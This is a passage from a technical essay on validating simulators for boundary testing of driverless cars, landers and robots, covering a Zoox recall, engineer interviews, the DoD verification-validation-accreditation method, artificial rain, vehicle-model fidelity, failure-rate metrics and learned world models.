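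All three projects had also designed their fault handling for hardware failures, but in each case the hardware was working. Ariane's specification required the inertial unit's computer to shut down after any software error, on the assumption that a backup would take over. Schiaparelli's designers assumed that a mismatch between radar and navigation meant a radar fault, and ispace's designers programmed the lander to discard suspicious altitude readings.

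Testers usually check fault-handling rules by simulating a breakdown. To see whether a rule can also act on healthy equipment, they can measure how close each normal run comes to triggering it and treat that distance as a safety margin. For the ispace lander, the margin would be how far the difference between measured and estimated altitude stays below the level at which the software rejects a reading. Testers can then search for runs with small margins long before any simulated mission fails. This requires a simulator that includes the rule, and Ariane's closed-loop simulations left it out.

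### A driverless taxi and a 40 mph boundary

Recall reports for driverless cars describe a defect and its repair, but may not explain what the company had simulated before the defect appeared. A 2025 recall report from the driverless-taxi company Zoox does describe how it used simulation after a crash.

Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes a defect in the software of its driverless taxis. When a car moved slowly out of a driveway towards the taxi's lane, the software could predict too confidently that the car would keep going, and plan a path that left too little time to avoid it if it stopped. On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox taxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. No one was injured, and the company suspended all driverless operations.

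Two days later, Zoox confirmed "with simulation and analysis" that the failure would occur only above 40 mph. It reopened the areas with lower maximum speeds and kept its cars off the faster Las Vegas routes. The company confirmed the root cause the following day and had updated all 270 affected vehicles by 17 April.

Zoox used a performance boundary based partly on simulation to decide where its driverless cars could operate. If the simulator produced false passes below 40 mph, the slower areas were not safe either. The report does not mention any physical test of the 40 mph figure before those areas reopened.

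The earlier braking example shows roughly how accurate the simulator had to be. With a friction coefficient of 0.8 and a delay of 0.2 seconds, a car needs 5.2 metres less to stop from 35 mph than from 40 mph. If stopping distance determines whether the cars collide, a simulator that overestimates the safety margin by more than 5.2 metres would place the boundary at 40 mph when the real one is below 35 mph. A modern simulator may well be more accurate than that, but the recall report gives no error figure.

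It also does not cover simulations from before the crash. Zoox may have simulated a similar driveway scenario and obtained a false pass, or it may never have tried one. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), on a taxi that started to move after a scooter rider had fallen beside it, has the same gap. It describes only simulation and vehicle tests run after the incident. To learn about simulators from such cases, investigators would need the developer's earlier test records.

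### What engineers say about their simulators

Interviews with engineers also cover problems that never led to an accident. For *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed nine people who develop or test driving systems at nine companies in Sweden, China, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan and Belgium, for about an hour each. They recruited seven of the nine through existing contacts and did not inspect the companies' tests. The study therefore shows what kinds of problems experienced engineers encounter, but not how common they are.

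The interviewees repeatedly mentioned the gap between simulation and reality. They said simulated sensors, materials and reflections can differ from real ones, and simplified scenes may omit objects that matter on the road. Some described lighting and shadows as costly or difficult to reproduce. They considered perception particularly hard to test because its errors carry over into the software that plans and controls the car's movements.

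Some hoped that techniques such as 3D Gaussian splatting, which reconstructs a scene as a cloud of small, soft-edged blobs, would improve simulation. They also noted that these still have trouble with physical materials, reflections and objects that change shape. A more realistic picture may therefore not be enough for a test that depends on how a surface reflects a sensor's signal.

The software under test may also differ from the software in the car. A senior engineer at a UK technology company explained that a neural network developed in a programming framework such as PyTorch may behave differently after engineers convert it for the car's less powerful computer. They may have to store its numbers less precisely, remove some of its connections or train a smaller network to imitate it. The network's response time can also change. If a boundary search uses the original network, the results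 may not apply to the version in the car, even if the simulated road is perfect.

According to Song and colleagues, companies rerun simulation tests after such changes. These tests will detect altered decisions if they use the converted network, but to detect delays they also need the car's computer or an accurate model of its timing. Ariane's engineers faced a similar choice about whether to include the real inertial unit in their tests.

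Eight of the nine interviewees described testing in stages, in which real software, hardware and finally a whole vehicle replace simulated parts. Engineers can run many tests in the early stages and use the later ones to expose problems such as communication delays. One tester also reported critical failures that occur only occasionally and are hard to reproduce under identical conditions.

Interviewees also had reservations about automatically generated tests. An engineering manager in Belgium warned that critical scenarios generated by optimisation algorithms or AI can become unrealistic. Unlike a false alarm, a failure in such a scenario might also occur in the real car if someone staged it, but the scenario might never arise in traffic. Engineers then have to decide whether the failure is worth fixing, and they can't settle that by reproducing it in a physical test.

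For *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios* (2023), Song, Engström and Runeson interviewed 13 people at seven companies in Sweden about how they find scenarios that could lead to harm. The researchers discussed methods based on expert knowledge, recorded data and algorithmic search, and noted that very few industrial applications of the methods academics were proposing had been published at the time.

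The interviewees described methods that were hard to implement, inadequate tools and uncertainty about how to judge the results. Song and colleagues concluded that every method had weaknesses and recommended combining them. This supports using search alongside other sources of scenarios rather than on its own. The two studies share a lead author and both include Swedish companies, so they are not fully independent evidence about the industry.

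In the 2026 interviews, engineers judged a simulator by the purpose of the test. A simulator that is adequate for checking how a car plans its route around obstacles may be unsuitable for checking whether the car's sensors detect them. But Song and colleagues found no established method among the companies for deciding when simulated scenarios are realistic enough, or when they cover enough of the situations a car will encounter on the road.

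## How a simulator is validated for boundary testing

The US Department of Defense (DoD) has a written method for deciding whether a simulation is good enough for its purpose. Its manual *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) sets out the method for programmes that use simulated results in place of live data. The basic procedure suits any simulator, but boundary search needs some extra checks.

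*Verification* checks that engineers built the model as specified, for example that the code solves the braking equation correctly. *Validation* compares the model with the real world. A braking model that uses a friction coefficient of 0.8 when the real value is 0.7 can pass verification but fail validation. *Accreditation* is an official decision that the model is acceptable for a specific purpose. DoD assigns that decision to the organisations responsible for testing, so the simulator's developers don't decide alone whether it is good enough.

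AcqNotes' *Verification Validation and Accreditation* reproduces the defence definition of validation, which concerns accuracy "from the perspective of the intended uses of the model". In the braking example, suppose engineers fit friction and delay to two real stops, from 10 and 15 m/s, but measure the first distance 0.3 metres too long and the second 0.3 metres too short. The fit gives a friction of 0.81 and a delay of 0.53 seconds, while the true values are 0.7 and 0.4. The errors in friction and delay nearly cancel, and the model puts the failure boundary at 18.0 m/s instead of 17.7. The model is therefore adequate if its intended use is to find the boundary on dry, flat roads to within 0.5 m/s.

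They then reuse the simulator for wet roads and enter the correct wet friction, 0.5. The fitted delay was acceptable for the earlier use, but nothing now offsets its error, so the boundary comes out at 14.8 m/s instead of 15.3 m/s, which is outside the tolerance.

### The procedure in order

Validation starts with identifying the decision the simulator will support. In the braking example, the engineers want to know how fast the car may drive when it can detect obstacles only 30 metres ahead. DoD requires an accreditation plan at the beginning that states the acceptability criteria and how much uncertainty the intended use can tolerate. A goal such as "realistic braking" would not define how much error is acceptable.

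The engineers then list the effects that could change a verdict, such as friction, brake delay, gradient, load, tyre wear and low sun. A DoD validation plan names the conditions that the tests will vary. It must also describe conditions that they will not vary, and parameters missing from the model, if these could significantly influence the results. *Real-Time Adaptive Abstraction and Approximation Using Validity Frames* (2023) describes a similar record, which includes "influencing factors" outside the model's control. If the list shows that the simulator doesn't model low sun, testers know that their results don't cover it. Outside specialists should review the list because they may know of effects that the engineers missed. For example, Schiaparelli's parachute model omitted an effect that NASA already knew about.

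Next, the engineers collect reference data from the real system under conditions that match those in the simulated runs. They need to know how large the measurement error is, because a comparison cannot reveal a simulator error much smaller than the measurement error. They also need repeated runs, since results can vary as widely as they did on the Californian test track.

DoD expects testers to calculate in advance how much data they need. If stopping distance from a given speed has a standard deviation of 1 metre, about six stops give a 90% chance of detecting a simulator error of 1.4 metres at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting an error of 0.5 metres takes about 42 stops.

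Engineers calibrate the simulator with one part of the data and hold back the rest for testing. DoD forbids validating a simulation with data used to create, fit or train it. The braking model has two adjustable values, so it can be fitted to match two stops exactly even when the measurements are wrong. A third stop, from 17 m/s, tests the model because it was not used in the fit. The fitted model predicts a stopping distance of 27.2 metres, and the car needs 27.8 metres.

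It is best to hold back a whole condition from calibration, such as the highest speed. If the model was calibrated on stops from 10 and 15 m/s, more stops from those speeds would not show whether it works at 17 m/s. If the engineers adjust the model after seeing the held-back result, that result becomes calibration data and they need a new test.

The team has to choose a metric and a tolerance before looking at the held-back data, because otherwise it could call almost any error acceptable. Here the tolerance depends on how precisely the team needs to locate the boundary to make its decision. Near the boundary, the safety margin falls by about 2.8 metres for each extra metre per second, so locating the boundary to within 0.5 m/s requires a margin error below 1.4 metres. The error of 0.7 metres at 17 m/s is acceptable, even after adding 0.3 metres for measurement error.

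The result applies to a *validated domain*, which *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (Braun, Steimle and colleagues, 2024) defines as the operating conditions under which a model is sufficiently valid. The braking tests cover dry, flat roads at 10 to 17 m/s. The simulated boundary at 18.0 m/s is just outside that range, so the engineers must test braking from a higher speed or justify the extrapolation.

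Finally, when the simulator or the system under test changes, testers repeat the checks that the change could affect. Good control software partly compensates for errors in the vehicle model, so a model that was adequate for one version of the driving software may be inadequate for a less robust version.

### Artificial rain as a sensor test

A simulation that matches reality at one stage between the outside world and the test verdict may not match it at the next. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this in a test lane where overhead nozzles spray water in front of a car's sensors. The spray is physical, but it stands in for real rain, so it needs validation just as software does.

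Test sites usually describe their rain by the intensity the operator selects, but the actual intensity can be quite different. Xia and colleagues cite earlier measurements from CARISSMA, a test facility in Germany, where settings of 10, 25 and 50 millimetres per hour produced averages of about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2. In their own lane, they took measurements at 45 points with a laser instrument that records the size and falling speed of drops. A single "drizzle" setting gave averages between 6.4 and 15.8 millimetres per hour along six paths, all within a strip 2.4 metres wide.

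The team had two sets of reference data from natural rain: about 10,000 one-minute records of raindrops, collected over a year in Zhengzhou, China, and 728 recordings from car sensors facing dummies. In the artificial rain, they placed the same type of lidar and dummy 20 metres apart and measured the number and strength of the laser points that came back from the dummy.

| Path | Equivalent real rainfall (mm/h) | Realism of drops (higher is better) | Lidar response compared with real rain |
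|---|---|---|---|
| I | 8.4 | 0.49 | Too many points |
| II | 13.2 | 0.23 | Near or below the low end |
| III | 13.0 | 0.25 | Near or below the low end |
| IV | 11.5 | 0.43 | Closer to the real range |
| V | 5.5 | 0.69 | Far too many points |
| VI | 8.3 | 0.46 | Closer to the real range |

On Path V, the lidar received more points from the dummy than it would in comparable real rain. Detection software tested there would probably have an easier task than on the road, which could produce false passes. Someone who checked only the drops would still have chosen Path V, because its drops were the most realistic.

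Xia and colleagues recommend Paths IV and VI, which did reasonably well on every measure. This is a sensible choice among the six, but not a full validation. The rain on Path VI is interpolated from the two neighbouring paths. The published uncertainty for Path IV, 0.31 millimetres per hour, is not an ordinary confidence interval because it includes penalty factors that the team devised. The team recognises that the lidar results can't independently confirm the ranking, because they helped to produce it. All the real reference data come from rain of up to 20 millimetres per hour, while some facilities test at more than 100. The team didn't check whether detection software misses the dummy equally often in artificial and real rain.

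### From vehicle motion to verdicts

Vehicle models need both open-loop and closed-loop tests. In an open-loop test, engineers feed recorded steering and pedal commands into the model and compare its motion with the real car's. In a closed-loop test, the driving software reacts to the simulated motion, so its corrections can hide a model error or make it larger. A model that matches the real car in an open-loop test may therefore still be inaccurate in a closed-loop test.

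In *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving*, Sagmeister, Kounatidis and colleagues (2026) compared closed-loop simulations with a real lap of Monza in which a driverless race car reached 267 km/h. They ran the same control software 30 times with each of eight vehicle models. The most detailed model had 14 degrees of freedom, and each of the other seven left out part of it or changed one of its values.

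The first comparison was between the simulated and real car's largest sideways deviation from its planned path. The detailed model was off by about 0.1 metres on average. Models with altered tyres, and a "single-track" model that merges the left and right wheels, were off by 0.3 to 0.4 metres, an error of more than 40%. All but one of the eight models tended to underestimate the real car's deviation, which is the dangerous direction of error for a safety test.

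A second metric compared the deviation along the whole lap. A model that ignores how weight shifts between the wheels did about 9% better than the detailed model on this metric, although its error on the first metric was twice as large. A team that chose its metric after seeing the results could have justified either model.

The detailed model's good result is weaker evidence than it looks. The team lacked data for the tyres and parts of the suspension, so they fitted the missing parameters to recorded driving, and the comparison covers only one real lap. Still, the finding that simplifications change closed-loop behaviour doesn't depend on that fit.

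Engineers also have to check whether simulated road users respond realistically to the car, as well as whether their paths look natural. A pedestrian replayed from a recording follows the recorded path exactly, whatever the car does. Suppose the recorded pedestrian stopped, but the software under test brakes earlier than the recorded car did. A real pedestrian might then keep walking, while the replayed one still stops.

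A simulator can match a vehicle's motion closely and still give the wrong pass or fail result, because two paths 10 centimetres apart can fall on opposite sides of a collision threshold. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DynLimit*, show another way that motion measures can mislead. They ran two driving programs through the same simulated manoeuvre and recorded the peak sideslip, the angle between where a car points and where it travels. The car with the larger sideslip completed the task, and the other broke a position rule. The vehicle model was deliberately generic, so this comparison is a reason for caution about metrics, but it doesn't show how a particular car would behave.

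Matching failures can also have different causes in simulation and reality, and checks of sensors and motion help to reveal this.

Validating every component doesn't validate the assembled simulator. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network connection between two computers that run different parts of a simulation, which adds a delay that neither part's model contains. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) reviews five frameworks for judging simulations and finds that all of them assess standalone models. How to extend them to assembled simulations remains unresolved. The frameworks also rely largely on what model suppliers report about their own work.

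### Accuracy at the boundary

A simulator can be accurate in ordinary driving but wrong at the performance boundary. In another experiment, Sagmeister and colleagues kept the car's route and changed its speed. They had no real laps at these slower and faster speeds, so they used the detailed model as the reference. At low acceleration, a model with 10% less tyre grip matched it most closely. Near the car's limit, that model's deviation was more than 18 times as large as that of any simplified model. Gentle cornering uses only part of the available grip, so an error in the total has little effect. Validation based on ordinary driving could therefore have selected the model that was least accurate near the limit, where a boundary search would use it.

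Engineers need reference data from near the boundary to validate the simulator there. They can run a rough search to estimate where the boundary is, then take physical measurements around it. Since this estimate may be wrong, the measurements should cover a wide band on both sides.

The tolerance must also be small compared with the safety margins that the simulator is used to estimate. The 1.4-metre tolerance was adequate for finding the braking boundary by speed. The margin changes much more slowly with the road's gradient, so the same tolerance leaves the boundary by gradient uncertain by about four percentage points, and the engineers need a more accurate simulator to find it.

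Boundary pairs are especially sensitive to simulator error because both members may have margins close to zero. In the underwater example, the two obstacle positions were 0.01 apart. If simulator error could move the boundary between them by 0.05, the pair doesn't locate the real boundary to within 0.01.

### Checking each scenario against the validated domain

Unless it is constrained, a search algorithm can leave the conditions for which engineers have validated the simulator. It often moves towards high speeds or heavy rain because failures are more common there. Each scenario therefore needs to be checked against the validated conditions.

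Braun and colleagues propose using *contracts* to choose simulation models for a test case. A model's contract specifies the conditions that the model assumes and the accuracy that it guarantees under them. The test case's contract specifies the test conditions and the accuracy needed for a trustworthy verdict. A set of models is suitable if its assumptions cover all the test conditions and its guaranteed accuracy is at least as high as the test requires. If several sets qualify, the engineers can use the one that needs the least computation.

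A run can start inside a model's validated domain and leave it later, so checking only the starting values can miss the problem. Suppose engineers have validated a tyre model up to a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s². The car may start out driving straight at moderate speed, until the software makes it swerve and the acceleration reaches 8 m/s². Monitors generated from the contracts can compare recorded values with the model's assumptions, during the run or afterwards, and report which variable left the domain and when.

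If the domain is a list of separate ranges, it can also include combinations of values that nobody has validated. For example, engineers may have tested high speed on dry roads and low speed on wet ones, but never high speed on wet roads, even though both values are within their ranges. With the 18 parameters of the underwater mission, most combinations will be unvalidated, so the domain has to describe which values were tested together or give a physical reason why the parameters don't interact.

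Runs outside the simulator's validated domain shouldn't count as passes or failures. The smart-home experiments used a third verdict, "abstain", for cases without adequate evidence, and the same label would work here. These runs should be kept in the results, because without them the edge of the validated domain could look like the edge of the failure region. They are good candidates for repeating with a better model or in a physical test.

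Braun and colleagues presented the contracts as a concept and did not test them on a working set of simulators. They also acknowledged that no description of road conditions is complete. A monitor can detect a speed above the validated range, but it cannot detect low sun if neither the simulator nor the contract includes it.

### How 98% agreement can hide every failure

Verdict agreement, the share of scenarios in which the simulator and reality give the same pass/fail result, is a natural final check, but a high rate can be worthless when failures are rare. If 200 of 10,000 scenarios (2%) fail in reality, Simulator A, which passes everything, has 98% agreement. Simulator B reports 200 failures, all in the wrong scenarios, and has 96% agreement. Simulator C reproduces 180 of the real failures, adds 300 false alarms, and has 96.8% agreement.

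| | Simulator A | Simulator B | Simulator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures reproduced | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| False alarms | 0 | 200 | 300 |
| Verdict agreement | 98% | 96% | 96.8% |
| False clearance risk | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Simulated failure rate | 0% | 2.0% | 4.8% |

Simulator A has the highest agreement but is useless for finding failures. Its false clearance risk, the share of simulated passes that fail in reality, is 2%, the same as the overall real failure rate, so a simulated pass adds no information. A pass in simulator C reduces the risk of failure about tenfold.

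The share of real failures that a simulator reproduces shows directly how many it misses, but measuring that share requires real failures. To show with 95% confidence that a simulator misses fewer than 10% of them, it must reproduce all of about 30 real failures. If 2% of scenarios fail, collecting 30 failures by random physical testing requires about 1,500 tests. Targeted tests can find failures sooner, but the measured share then applies only to the kinds of scenarios targeted.

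### Risk Estimation Fidelity

Some decisions depend on the overall failure rate more than on individual verdicts. For these, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, propose a measure called Risk Estimation Fidelity (REF). Let θ̂ʳ be the failure probability per scenario that testers estimate from real tests, and θ̂ˢ the estimate from simulation. A simulator achieves (ε, α)-REF if

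P(|θ̂ˢ − θ̂ʳ| < ε) > 1 − α

The estimates from the simulated and real samples differ by less than a chosen tolerance ε with a confidence of more than 1 − α. The difference comes from random error in each sample and from the simulator's bias. More tests reduce the random error, but only a better simulator reduces the bias.

In the paper's worked example, 17 of 500 real scenarios end in a near miss (3.4%), compared with 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The calculated probability that the two rates are within the tolerance of 2 percentage points is about 83%, short of the required 95%. Doubling the number of simulated runs raises it to about 91%. The testers then improve the simulator. It now produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs, and the probability just exceeds 95%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that testers next run the simulator on a larger scale and check REF again as real data arrive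 after deployment.

The calculation assumes that the scenarios are independent and that testers draw them according to how often they occur in use. It also needs enough failures for a normal approximation. If 500 real tests and 2,000 simulated ones all pass, the estimates agree, but the real failure rate could still be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence. Zhao and colleagues point out this weakness and say that testers must supplement the statistics with evidence about the simulator's physical models and development.

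Another problem with the example is that the testers improve the simulator after it fails the comparison, then compare it with the same 500 real scenarios. If those scenarios guided the improvement, they have become calibration data, and the testers need a new sample of real scenarios to validate the improved simulator.

The main difficulty with using REF for boundary testing is that it compares failure rates, not which scenarios fail. Suppose 10 of 500 real tests fail, matching the 2% rate in the table above, and each simulator is run 2,000 times. Simulator B, which finds none of the real failures, would produce about 40 failures and pass the REF test, with a probability above 99%. Simulator C, which finds 90% of the real failures, would produce about 96 failures and fail the test, with a probability of about 15%.

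Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that two close estimates can come from very different failures, and they don't intend REF to replace other fidelity measures. They also suggest penalizing missed hazards more than false alarms, which would help simulator C. But a boundary search chooses scenarios that are close to failure, regardless of how often they occur, so even a sound REF result for everyday driving doesn't validate the boundaries the search reports.

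### Conditions too dangerous to reproduce

One objection is that engineers simulate many situations because they can't stage them safely, and validation matters most in those situations. Some are easier to stage than they seem. The Californian team's car, for example, struck a dummy, and nobody was hurt. But using a dummy doesn't help engineers stage a high-speed rollover or a Mars landing.

DoD allows engineers to validate a model by breaking it into parts and validating each part and all the connections between them. For example, a laboratory can load a tyre to its limit without endangering a car. This works well when engineers understand how the parts interact, but the part tests must cover the conditions of the full mission. Ariane 5's inertial units had passed separate tests that never included the rocket's own trajectory.

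Engineers can also test with scaled-down vehicles. A model car has real sensors and motors, and it can crash repeatedly at little cost. Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that physical tests at reduced scale don't by themselves establish that results transfer to full-size vehicles. Engineers need a physical argument that the effect they are testing also occurs at full scale. Tests at reduced speed, such as Schiaparelli's cancelled parachute drop, need the same kind of argument.

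Recorded incidents provide data that nobody would create deliberately. The DoD accepts live data from training and combat as well as from planned tests. Engineers used Ariane's recorded trajectory to reproduce its failure. Reproducing an incident is a useful check on a simulator if it requires no special tuning. But recordings are often incomplete, and engineers who adjust the missing details until the simulator reproduces the crash have used the incident to calibrate the simulator rather than validate it. A collection of accidents is also of little use for measuring false alarms, because it contains no safe runs.

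Where no real data exist, engineers can extrapolate from established physical laws, compare the simulator with a more detailed one, or ask specialists to review it. They then have to state the remaining uncertainty. The DoD requires numerical estimates of both random and systematic error, even when comparison with live data may be impossible, but the estimates can be rough. For the braking model, engineers can estimate the error by varying friction and delay over plausible ranges, but the resulting error range can be far too narrow if the model omits an important effect.

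Under the DoD manual, an uncertainty estimate is not a full substitute for real data, and in some cases a simulator may not be accredited for a part of the operating range that lacks live data. Engineers can still use the simulator there to look for possible failures, but they can't use its passes as evidence of safety.

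## Validating simulators that are learned from data

A *world model* is a neural network that generates the next observation, such as a set of camera images, from earlier observations and an action. The driving software processes the images and steers or brakes, the network generates the next images, and the cycle repeats. When a car stops too soon in a physics-based simulator, engineers can measure the real tyres and correct the simulator's friction value. A world model has no such value to correct, because whatever it has learned about tyres, sunlight or pedestrians is in its weights, where engineers can't simply look it up.

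### What a world model adds

In an engineered simulator such as CARLA, programmers write the rules for how cars move and what sensors detect. Other simulators reconstruct a real place from recordings, for example with Gaussian splatting, and engineers can compare the result with the original footage. *Cam2Sim* (2026) tested the same driving software three times each in the real world, in plain CARLA and with reconstructed camera images. The paths driven with reconstructed images were closer to the real ones than those driven in plain CARLA.

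A reconstruction has gaps in areas the original camera did not record. Waymo (2026) reports that reconstructed scenes break down visually when the simulated route differs too much from the recorded one. Waymo's world model, built on Google DeepMind's general-purpose model Genie 3, generates the missing views. Engineers can also use text prompts to change the weather or time of day, or to add something Waymo's cars have never encountered, such as a tornado.

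The best argument for learned simulators is that they may reproduce effects nobody thought to program. An engineered simulator that leaves out the sun's angle can't reproduce the glare that blinds a camera at sunset, but a network trained on thousands of recorded sunsets may. However, a model that can generate new events also produces scenes with nothing to check them against. Waymo can compare a generated sunset with real ones, but it can't check a generated tornado against its own recordings. Its announcement includes many generated scenes but no comparison of simulated and real outcomes.

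### Rare actions and thin data

Most world models learn from logs in which human drivers or existing software chose the actions. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, point out that such a model is reliable only for the combinations of situation and action that appear in the logs. They call the lack of data on other combinations the *action-coverage gap*. A boundary search reaches these missing combinations because it favours late braking, hard swerves and near-collisions, which careful drivers avoid. An engineered model can also be wrong under those conditions, as the race-car simulations were near the limit of grip, but its equations still constrain its output, whereas a network has no such constraint when it extrapolates.

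The errors can favour the system under test. In the first version of *WorldGym* (2025), Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues ran a robot-arm controller in a world model and compared its success rates with those in LIBERO, an engineered simulator. With the controller's normal actions, the world model underestimated success in all four groups of tasks. When the team added random noise to the actions, the error reversed:

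| Noise level | Success in LIBERO | Success in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 12% |

At the lowest noise level, the world model produced 50 successes per 100 runs and LIBERO produced nine. Even if all nine were among the 50, the world model's other 41 successes (82%) would be false. These figures are averages over four repeats with wide error margins, and LIBERO, the reference, is itself a simulator.

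Other studies report the same optimism in learned simulators. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a generated video in which a robot cleanly lifts a milk carton, although the real attempt failed and the model's instructions described the failure. The paper attributes the error to training data that consisted mostly of successes. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both world models tested made tasks easier than they were for the real robot, though the comparison used only five real runs per controller and task.

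Extra training can reduce the bias. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that it cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, again measured against a simulator. But a less optimistic model isn't necessarily more accurate, since a model that always predicts failure has no optimism and still can't locate a boundary. In *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), training on newly collected failures reduced optimism by 12.4 percentage points, but it also lowered the predicted value of actions that succeeded.

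The carmaker Xiaomi fills the gap in its training data with synthetic examples. According to *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), its developers added collisions, road departures and aggressive manoeuvres from CARLA and other graphics software, along with hazards from a video generator. The network may learn CARLA's errors from these examples, in which case comparing the trained model with CARLA would be a poor check on how it simulates crashes.

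### The admissibility ladder

Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence for a world model used in testing. Each level requires all the levels below it.

| Level | What developers have to show |
|---|---|
| L0: generation quality | The video is coherent and stable. |
| L1: response to actions | Different actions lead to correspondingly different results. |
| L2: declared envelope | Within stated conditions and a stated length of run, the model's reactions match measured reality. Outside them, the simulator detects the problem and refuses the input. |
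| L3: attribution of failures | Testers can tell whether the simulator or the system under test caused a failure. |
| L4: transfer of verdicts | Within the envelope, good results in simulation predict good results in reality. |

A simulated verdict counts as evidence of safety only at L4. The envelope at L2 resembles the validated domain of an engineered simulator, and refusing an input is like the "abstain" verdict in the smart-home experiments. But engineers can write down the range of speeds for which they have tested a tyre model, whereas the limits of a world model depend on the statistics of its training data. Oefinger and colleagues acknowledge that no detector of unfamiliar inputs yet works across different kinds of robot.

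Attribution matters because a generated car can vanish or change shape, and this simulation error may cause the software under test to fail. L3 requires data on real failures, which are scarce. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) takes a small step in this direction with two checks meant to show that the simulation did not cause a driving planner's failures inside a world model.

The ladder is a proposal, and its creators say that nobody has yet tested whether the levels are sufficient or in the right order. Testers can measure the gap between a world model and reality for any scenario they can stage physically, and L4 requires them to do so. The creators therefore go too far when they call the gap "immeasurable" on the grounds that no recording exists of the futures the model generates.

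### Two driving models on 400 clips

To try out the lower levels, Oefinger and colleagues compared two openly available driving models, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025). They used 400 clips from a public driving dataset, 50 for each of eight manoeuvres, such as curving left or stopping. Each model received a commanded path and generated a video. A separate network then estimated the car's manoeuvre and path from the video.

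| | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Video score (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Performed the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Ended within 3 m of the commanded endpoint | 8% | 28% |
| Longest run with an average error within 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista did better on the Fréchet Video Distance, which compares statistical features of generated and real footage, but Epona followed commands better on every measure. A developer who chose by this video score would therefore have picked the model that responded less accurately to the driving software. Both models responded poorly to commands to start or stop, which is a serious weakness for braking tests.

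The comparison wasn't entirely even, because the team scored existing Vista videos but generated the Epona videos through their own adapter. The path estimates have an average error of 0.77 metres on real footage, but the gap between the models is much larger.

Even Epona's 3.2 seconds is short for boundary testing. GENBO counted a car as safe only after 12.5 seconds in its lane. The 1.8-metre limit, half the width of an American lane, is also looser than the 1.4-metre tolerance in the braking example. It applies to distance from the commanded path, not from the path a real car would take. On ice, a real car would slide off the commanded path, so a model that followed the command exactly would be wrong. The team did not compare the models' reactions with measured vehicle motion or test whether the models could reject unfamiliar inputs, both of which L2 requires, and did not test L3 or L4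 at all.

Two models are enough to show that video quality and response to actions sometimes diverge, but not how often. In a much larger study, *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that simulators with better video also tend to give more accurate verdicts. They chained 324,000 generated segments into complete robot episodes, which people scored against real outcomes. Measures of visual fidelity had an average correlation of 0.78 with these scores. Part of that correlation comes from the scoring scale, which gives two points for the right outcome and one more for good video. Measures of how steady the background stays had a negative correlation, because a frozen video scores well on them even though it doesn't respond to any action.

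### Comparisons with real robots and cars

Most comparisons with real outcomes involve robot arms, for which a failed attempt has minor consequences. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives *WorldGym*'s correlation between simulated and real success rates as 0.78 on a set of tabletop tasks. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher correlation of 0.989 with a real-world leaderboard, based on 4,186 simulated runs with eight controllers that started from the first camera images of real robot tests. With eight controllers, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.94 to almost 1. This is strong evidence that a world model can distinguish better controllers from worse ones, and the evaluation took only 100 hours of processing time on a high-end AI chip.

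Xiaomi's developers compared six versions of their driving software in the world model and in real cars. They report that the versions ranked the same in both for hazardous lane changes and late braking, with correlations of −0.88 and −0.84. They don't explain why the correlations are negative, but one scale may count good results and the other bad ones. With only six versions, the 95% interval for the stronger correlation runs from −0.24 to −0.99. The company presents the two behaviours as examples and gives no figures for others.

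A world model can also find failures that physical tests confirm. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes a search for unsafe behaviour in edited images of a robot's workspace. In one scene, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand. The researchers recreated such scenes with real props and observed the unsafe behaviours that the model had predicted. Such tests can reveal false alarms, but they don't check whether scenes that the model predicted to be safe are actually unsafe.

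In many of these studies, a second AI model watches the generated video and judges whether the robot succeeded. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reports a test of such a judge on 48 recordings of real robots, half of them failures. The judge scored six of the 24 failures as successes and made no other errors. It therefore missed a quarter of the failures, not counting any errors in the world model itself. Quevedo and colleagues had found very few errors of this kind with a different judge, so testers need to check each judge they use.

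Jeon and colleagues instructed their judge to give partial credit for progress made before the video broke down. If a robot picks up the right object and the object then disappears, the controller still gets credit for picking it up. This is fair when comparing controllers, but a safety tester needs to know whether the robot would have dropped the object.

### Ranking systems and locating boundaries

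A simulator can rank systems perfectly and still put every failure boundary in the wrong place. Suppose three versions of the driving software in the braking example have delays of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 seconds. With the real friction of 0.7, they can stop in time from 19.0, 17.7 and 16.6 m/s. A simulator with a friction of 0.8 gives 20.2, 18.8 and 17.5 m/s. The ranking is right and the correlation is almost exactly 1, but each boundary is about 1 m/s too high, and all speeds between the real and simulated boundaries are false passes. The same problem occurred in *WorldGym*, where the world model ranked the noisy controllers correctly but greatly overestimated their success.

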